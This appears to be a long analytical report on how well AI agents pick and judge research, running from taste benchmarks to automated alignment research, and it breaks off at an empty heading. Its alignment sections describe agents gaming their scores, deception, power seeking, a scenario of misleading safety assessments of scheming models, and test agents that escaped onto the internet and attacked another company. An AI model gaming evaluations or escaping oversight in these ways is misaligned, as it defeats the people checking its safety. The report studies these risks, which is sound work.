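| Proposed difference | Evidence that it is one of degree | Evidence that it is one of kind |
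|---|---|---|
| Agents work across stages | Code and drafts multiply but finished studies don't, and quality falls when people stop stepping in | Studies that people see only at the start and the end are as good as those they steer throughout |
| Agents accept loose instructions | A detailed plan keeps giving better results than a one-sentence request | Both give equally good results, even when the request leaves important choices open |
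| Agents do the new tasks | People still do most evaluation and supervision of agents years after those jobs appeared | Agents take over each new job before people can train for it |
| Agents improve fast and run as copies | Laboratories take years to change their hiring, and unreliability keeps people on routine work | Weaknesses disappear within months, including in work that software can't check, and hiring follows |
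| Agents learn judgment | Agents choose well only by the measure used in training, or where software can check the answer | Years later, projects chosen by agents have turned out as well as those chosen by experts, by measures not used in training |

The GitHub figures are evidence of how far agents work across stages, at least for software so far. A laboratory could cheaply test how well agents handle loose instructions by giving an agent the same project twice, once as a sentence and once as a full plan, and asking graders to compare the results without knowing which was which. Judgment takes longest to test because the value of a research problem may take five years or more to become clear, and by then laboratories would be using very different agents from the ones that chose it. Students and funders who have to decide now can only use quicker and cruder tests of whether agents recognise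 good research.

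## How well AI agents choose and judge research today

Tests that give results within weeks have to compare an agent's choices with something already available, such as the step a researcher took next or the proposal that experts preferred. Several such tests appeared in 2026, and AI companies published figures on how often people still steer their agents. Agents now carry out research very well, but they are still worse than experienced researchers at choosing what research to do, and there is only limited evidence that they are catching up.

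Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how fast execution has improved. Each time the company releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the multiples themselves.

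People also get more done with newer models. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that adapts an existing AI model to new data. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. In both tests, someone else had already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

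### Choosing the next step

Anthropic used records of its own researchers' work to test a small kind of choice, which step to take next. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In these sessions it found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily sidetracked the work. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

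Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, or about 66 of 129 moments. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%, or about 83 moments, about 17 more than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so neither score shows that the model had better judgment than the researcher. If there were four sensible next steps and the researcher took the worst, a model that picked one of the four at random would beat the researcher three times out of four. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is not like for like, and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models with each other. The test is reasonable for that purpose, since every model was tested on the same moments.

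The judge could recognise a step in the right direction because it had information about what finally worked. It could also see where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess how that would have turned out. Because the judge was a version of Claude, it might have favoured suggestions that sounded like its own.

Anthropic checked for this bias with a second set of 127 moments, in which the researcher's next move had been strong. In this set, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured Claude would have favoured it in both sets.

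The 20% also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a researcher always followed the model. Let d be the share of her decisions that are detours. If the model wins 64% of those and 20% of the others, then

share of decisions on which the model does better = 0.64d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

| Share of decisions that are detours | Share on which the model does better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
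| 50% | 42% |
| 75% | 53% |

The model does better than the researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of her decisions are detours. This estimate probably understates the model's ability slightly, because a model that suggested the same good step as the researcher would not beat her, and some of the other 80% may have been such ties. The 20% is also a figure for the models as a group, and Mythos Preview may have done better. She could do best by consulting the model only at the detours, but she takes detours because she doesn't recognise them in advance.

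Anthropic calls the result an early signal and argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such next steps. That is fair for an investigation that has already started, but a researcher had chosen what to investigate in all these sessions, and Anthropic reports that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals. Anthropic says that junior staff receive a defined task, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. The detour test concerns the middle level.

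### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) comes closer to testing problem selection. It tests whether AI models given two proposals for AI safety research can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. The researchers discarded poor questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. One was what research would help if a company's tests kept showing strong defences against malicious instructions while new attacks got through in practice. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to the questions.

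Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if, after discussion, one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal for the models to identify.

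The filtering was necessary because the researchers at first hardly agreed at all.

| Judgments | How often other researchers agreed |
|---|---|
| All judgments, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident judgments, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The 77% is an estimate, because for many pairs no outside researcher had scored both proposals. For those pairs, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

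The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 scored highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the leaders on general tests of agents, did about as well as guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points either way. Fable 5's 60%, the best score, is barely outside the range expected from guessing. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% roughly half the time. The pairs also share proposals, so they provide less evidence than 92 independent pairs would.

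Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Baig and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models could do before answering, and Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored each proposal without seeing the other, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Both formats used the same 92 pairs, though, so the second result adds less evidence than a result from new pairs would.

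Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

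Faults like these look easier to fix than a general lack of judgment, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Showing the models examples of researchers' past preferences was less promising. It helped only some models, and the written explanations suggest that models often used the examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked.

The judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* picked the more-cited paper in 83% of pairs. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas the models tested on TASTE had no special training for it, which may explain part of the difference between 83% and 60%. Part of the difference probably also comes from the task, since one AI model wrote all the proposals in the TASTE test set, and they differ less from each other than a famous paper does from an ignored one.

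### Agreeing with experts and being right

Even the human figure of 77% measures agreement, and experts can agree and be wrong. Suppose two researchers each have a probability p of correctly picking the better proposal, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Researchers who are right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, the same figure as for the confident judgments in TASTE. By this formula, the 77% agreement on the final pairs would mean each researcher was right about 87% of the time, and the 53% agreement before discussion would mean about 62%.

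These estimates are too generous if the researchers make the same mistakes, which seems likely. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people in a small field read many of the same papers. If most of them overrate a fashionable method, they will agree more often even though their judgments are less accurate. A model that predicted their preferences perfectly would also overrate the method.

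The experts' opinion stands in for research results much as a disease model stands in for patients in drug research, and nobody has measured how well it predicts those results. Measuring this would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results some years later, ideally with judges who did not know which one the experts had preferred. That would be expensive, and the judges would still have to agree on which project had turned out better.

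Baig and colleagues used agreement with experts as their standard because the hardest tasks have no other. They also point out that a model that predicts experts' judgments well could stand in for researchers' feedback in real work. This matters for jobs because a manager deciding whether to keep a human reviewer will compare the model with that reviewer, and no one knows how often either is right. An agent could therefore take over judging proposals as soon as it matched the people who do it now, even if they judge poorly.

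The filtered pairs are also the easy cases. A funder who can afford only one of two decent proposals faces a choice more like the unfiltered judgments, on which experts agreed 53% of the time. When agreement is that close to chance, a model can't score much above chance at predicting the experts' opinions, and a low score would be weak evidence about its judgment.

### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

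Later models have done well on many tests since August, but a November test of judgment shows the same weakness. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete in METR's tests now doubles about every four months, down from seven. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

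In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

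Whether an evaluation is useful is again a matter of expert opinion. But these experts were the people who would have used the evaluations, and disagreement among them can't easily explain a count of zero useful evaluations. The result also supports Narayanan's claim that evaluating AI is new work that resists automation, at least for the design of evaluations as of November.

The same report gives a reason judgment might improve more slowly. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Success is easy to reward when a program can check the answer, but difficult when it is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

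Anthropic also considers the possibility that research taste is one more skill at which AI systems fail for a while and then become good. Its examples of such skills are explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, which models once did badly. The rise from 51% to 64% in the detour test fits this view. The TASTE scores are too noisy to show a trend, so they neither support nor contradict it.

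### How much steering people still do

Company records cover real work, but they count things that only roughly correspond to judgment. The best-known figure is OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is running time, equal to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day. It includes time from agents that run in parallel or were started by other agents. An agent that spent four hours on a hopeless approach would add half a workday to the total.

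OpenAI also measured whether the agents succeeded. It used an AI classifier to pick out tasks with a known outcome and to estimate how long each would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

That figure could overstate or understate the need for people. Every intervention counts the same, whether it was a word of encouragement or the correction that saved the project. The figure also covers only tasks that researchers gave to an agent, and they presumably held back some that they expected it to get wrong. A person defined every task, so even when an agent succeeded without intervention, a researcher had chosen what it worked on.

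Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a similar figure in its October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes that AI had largely written rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

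In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent progress. The phrase can mean AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later ones, which fits a laboratory where people guide nearly every change. It often means an AI system that builds its successor by itself, which would be hard to reconcile with the 88%. Even in the first sense, the remark is hard to reconcile with the company's October report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work, or he may have been more enthusiastic than the company was in its report.

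#### Anthropic's claims, before and after checking

When Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview early in 2026, there were claims that it had made major research contributions, but these contributions looked smaller once the company investigated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in April, acknowledges that the model improved more than the earlier trend predicted, but attributes the extra improvement to factors other than AI speeding up research. The company concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

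By the autumn, METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main estimate, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

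The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reassuring finding from April may therefore have held for about three months.

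None of this shows that the agents chose the research. By the weak-link formula, a team doubles its pace if half of its work becomes instant, and people could still make every important decision in the other half. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. In Anthropic's published attempt to automate a piece of alignment research, the agents designed all of their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

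If agents carry out research and people choose what to pursue, choosing should become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has also become a bottleneck. We would expect this if agents complemented judgment, and for now it makes people who choose well more valuable.

How long that lasts is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The METR results make this less far-fetched than it would have seemed a year earlier. But leading research includes choosing it, so the extrapolation holds only if agents' judgment improves as fast as their ability at the work they already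 do well.

### Scientists who ask ChatGPT for ideas

Outside the AI companies, scientists already involve AI in choosing what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists worked in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, and had joined an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but 68% of the scientists also used ChatGPT to explore or develop research ideas. Scientists needed to send only three such messages over the study period to be included in that 68%.

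Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives a breakdown of scientists' idea-related messages to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically brought the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

| What the scientist did | Share of idea-related messages |
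|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea | About 36% |
| Brought a specific question for it to work on | About 35% |
| Asked it to propose research questions | About 23% |
| Could not be classified | About 6% |

So in about seven messages out of ten, the scientist had supplied the starting point. The 23% is still striking, because compilers and sequencing machines had no role in choosing what to study.

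The scientists also judged ChatGPT's answers, following up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. In a survey of 251 of them, about 45% said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value. They estimated that they worked almost twice as fast overall with ChatGPT. They also estimated that coding would take nearly three times as long without it, and coming up with ideas twice as long.

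There are several reasons not to rely heavily on those estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, cites an outsider, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who observes that people are bad at judging their own productivity, especially if they are enthusiastic about AI. Everyone in the study had chosen to sign up for an AI programme. To protect the scientists' privacy, nobody at OpenAI read the messages, so nobody could check by hand how the software had sorted them. OpenAI was also studying its own product.

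The largest gap, which Liao acknowledges, is that we don't know how many of ChatGPT's ideas ended up in published papers or what became of them. A scientist might ask for twenty research questions and use none, or use the first one because it sounded sensible. The message counts would look the same, even though she exercised judgment only in the first case.

Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that scientists who take ideas from AI will cluster on the same popular topics. Her concern fits a finding cited by Bisht and colleagues that the range of topics narrowed as scientists took up AI. More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid its use by reviewers. AI is therefore already influencing which results other scientists believe, but no test has established how well it judges those results.

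### Solving problems and choosing them

The most impressive AI research of 2026 was in mathematics, and readers could easily take it as evidence of judgment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with known answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists the company's results on open questions. In September an internal system produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In October OpenAI released a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows more accurate counts of the primes up to any given size. Its other October results were on the concentration of waves, limits on efficient computation and the foundations of quantum field theory.

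Mathematicians had posed most of these questions, some long before anyone thought of giving them to a computer. They had already established that the Navier–Stokes problem was worth solving, which partial answers would count and what a full solution had to prove. An agent that solves such a problem shows enormous skill, but it doesn't show good judgment about which problems to work on if someone else chose the problem.

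This separation is not complete, because proving a hard theorem requires a system to judge what deserves time, including which approach to try, which intermediate result to aim for and when to give up. A mathematician who made these judgments well would get credit for it. The September proof took thousands of agents, but brute force alone does not find proofs that experts had missed for decades, so agents can make good research choices in at least some settings.

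In those settings, a wrong choice soon becomes apparent. A failed line of proof reaches a step that nobody can complete, and a program can check a finished proof. The detour test is partly similar, since a researcher usually finds out within a session why the training run crashed. Agents do worse at choosing between two proposals, designing a useful evaluation and picking a new direction, where feedback is slower. How well agents choose may therefore depend on how quickly they get feedback, and they can already make some of the choices that people call judgment.

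In a biology project with Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI, thousands of OpenAI's agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with published findings, and suggested biological mechanisms that could explain those effects. Suggesting a mechanism is a step towards choosing what to study, but nobody will know whether the agents picked well until scientists test the suggestions in the laboratory. On its *Science* page, OpenAI describes physics work in which GPT-6 Astra contributed at a later stage, helping to turn an existing idea for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces, into a detailed proof.

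The effect on employment depends on how long a field can keep solvers busy with questions it already has. Mathematics has many open questions that people have already stated precisely, including the 4,000 or so that OpenAI gave its model. While these last, a laboratory needs few people to choose problems, because earlier mathematicians have already posed them. As they run out, the ability to pose good new questions becomes scarcer and more valuable, unless agents can do that too by then.

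## Why checking results matters most in alignment research

Alignment research is the part of AI safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of this work can be scored. For example, a researcher who wants a model to stop flattering its users can count how often it does so before and after training, and an agent can repeat the count as often as needed. Other work, such as deciding whether all the tests a company has run are good evidence that a new model is safe, has no score. Agents made rapid progress on the scored work in 2026, but it is hard to tell whether they are making progress on the rest.

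### Weak models supervising strong ones

If AI systems become more capable than the people who train them, people will have to correct work that they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up better than the weak one.

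In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

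Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time that cost about $18,000 including computing. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments, and shared results and code with one another.

People chose the problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. People also built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, and wrote the scoring. They gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. These short hints were the most useful human direction during the research. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little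 under 0.7. A detailed workflow made them do much worse.

The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, which was still double the human result on code. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

Then Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the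 particular models and data they work with. A high score, like a disease model in drug research, is only as useful as its predictive validity, and the first check at full scale was discouraging.

### Agents that fix one failure at a time

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks.

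For each one, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel, each proposing a training method and writing a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They continued for 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

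A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

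The version of the paper on Anthropic's website has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
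| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
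| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held up in nearly all of the tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents needed a varied set of tests, which people had chosen and validated by hand. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without improving alignment. The researchers disqualified the attempts they caught, which made up 2.4% of the methods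 in August.

The study's check for side effects was weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were small, so the check let through drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers accept that the check rules out only a collapse in ability.

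#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

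The contest was uneven because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The most striking comparison also overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

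A second comparison is more relevant to the value of human judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the same literature and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Human researchers had already supplied much of the judgment by inventing the techniques and publishing the ones that worked. A failure that nobody had studied would be a harder test of the agents.

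In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the 65% is not an independent result. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

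In both studies, people supplied a good test and agents found methods that passed it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

### How honest agents could produce misleading safety assessments

Some alignment questions have no good test to give the agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

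1. A company uses its current agents to help study its next model. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real thing.
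3. Such judgments are hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear measure of success and on which human judges make systematic errors.
4. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make errors that people don't notice.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the company might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model.
6. So agents must do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a proven way to train them to.

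The history of science supports the third step. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, without good evidence. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their judgment was poor, but they could run more experiments.

Human researchers make errors too, so the argument depends on agents' errors being harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think they are. An agent may make a mistake that no person would, so reviewers don't look for it. For example, an agent running the safety researcher's experiment with exam and office prompts might put a word like "test" in a file name that the model can see, which would ruin the comparison. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may rush. Eventually, agents' arguments may become too complex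 for people to follow.

#### Training against flawed judges

Another reason is that agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of. Suppose agents write 100 safety studies, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 8 of the 10, they accept 92 studies, and about 2% of those are flawed. Suppose more training on the reviewers' approval then halves the number of flawed studies but makes the remaining flaws harder to see. If reviewers catch only 1 of 5, they accept 99 studies, and about 4% of those are flawed. An accepted study is now nearly twice as likely to be flawed, even though the agents make fewer mistakes and reviewers reject almost nothing.

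The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured this effect in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues cite existing problems, such as convincing but false mathematical proofs and models that oversell incomplete work. People currently catch many of these errors fairly easily. The argument is a forecast that catching them will get harder as the work gets more difficult.

#### Correlated errors

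An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound, if the person combining the studies treats them as more independent than they are. Suppose a company starts with a 20% suspicion that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies. Each would certainly give a reassuring result if the model were safe, and would do so half the time if the model were scheming. All ten are reassuring. The remaining probability that the model is scheming is

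0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 0.8)

where q is the chance that all ten studies would reassure the company about a scheming model. If the studies are independent, q is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the probability falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose that there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, and would be reassuring whatever the truth. Then q is about 0.051, and the probability is about 1 in 80. More studies using the same theory would hardly help, because q can't fall below 0.05.

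Agents make this problem worse when they are copies of one model, because their shared training gives them the same blind spots. Human reviewers also share biases, as do studies that use the same methods.

The August study contains a harmless example of the difficulty. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten training methods. The methods probably did harm this ability, but the evidence is weaker than a count of ten suggests. If the training had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent falls would happen about once in 1,000 times. The ten methods ran on only five models, though, and methods tested on the same model share a baseline score. If that baseline were too high by luck, every method on that model would look harmful. If the results for each model always moved together, ten falls would happen about once in 32 times.

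#### Whether anyone can train agents for this work

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. One is to train them on a similar task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and so learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns the wrong thing. The other way, called scalable oversight, is to improve the checking, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute comes down to a point a person can judge. Some of those points would still be matters of judgment, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

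The fifth step of the argument is somewhat too strong, since models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe still give some warning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had found a way onto the internet. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents show companies where their safety tests have failed, though this one harmed another company. They give less warning of scheming, because a scheming model would avoid giving itself away early.

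### Whether checkable research is enough

Two essays by other researchers offer more hopeful answers to parts of this argument, though neither responds directly to Bowkis and colleagues. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the April study, acknowledges much of the problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though it focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. But Leike thinks researchers may not need to solve those tasks first.

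Researchers can turn a lot of alignment work into scored work. They can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and use automated audits to measure how often finished models misbehave. They can also write a list of criteria, let agents optimise against it, and tighten it when the agents exploit it. The August study supports this approach, since its methods worked on tests that the agents had never seen. But in the April trial with Sonnet 4, a method that scored very well in small models gave almost no improvement in a large one. The researchers discovered this only because they could measure the result in the large model too. They might have no such second measurement for scheming in a model more capable than its examiners.

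Leike also argues that alignment researchers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need to build a trustworthy automated researcher about as good as they are and let it do the rest, and they will be able to understand its work because alignment is their field. But understanding research doesn't guarantee catching its errors. In the TASTE test, experienced safety researchers who scored proposals alone agreed with one another barely more often than chance. People would also have to establish that the automated researcher is trustworthy before relying on it, which takes the kind of safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

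Finally, Leike argues that researchers can make up for an agent's poor research taste by having agents try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the interesting ones. Drug companies did something similar with screening robots, and their results depended on how good the filter was. Replication catches lucky results, but a copy of the same model is likely to repeat a systematic mistake. A comment on Leike's essay adds that every part of research requires judgment, including choosing what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check that judgment separately.

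Leike observes that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time in alignment research. If they took 5%, automating everything else would make research up to 20 times faster. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. Their answers indicate how much work the tools were already doing, but not how reliable the research would be without those people.

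#### Automating the easier research first

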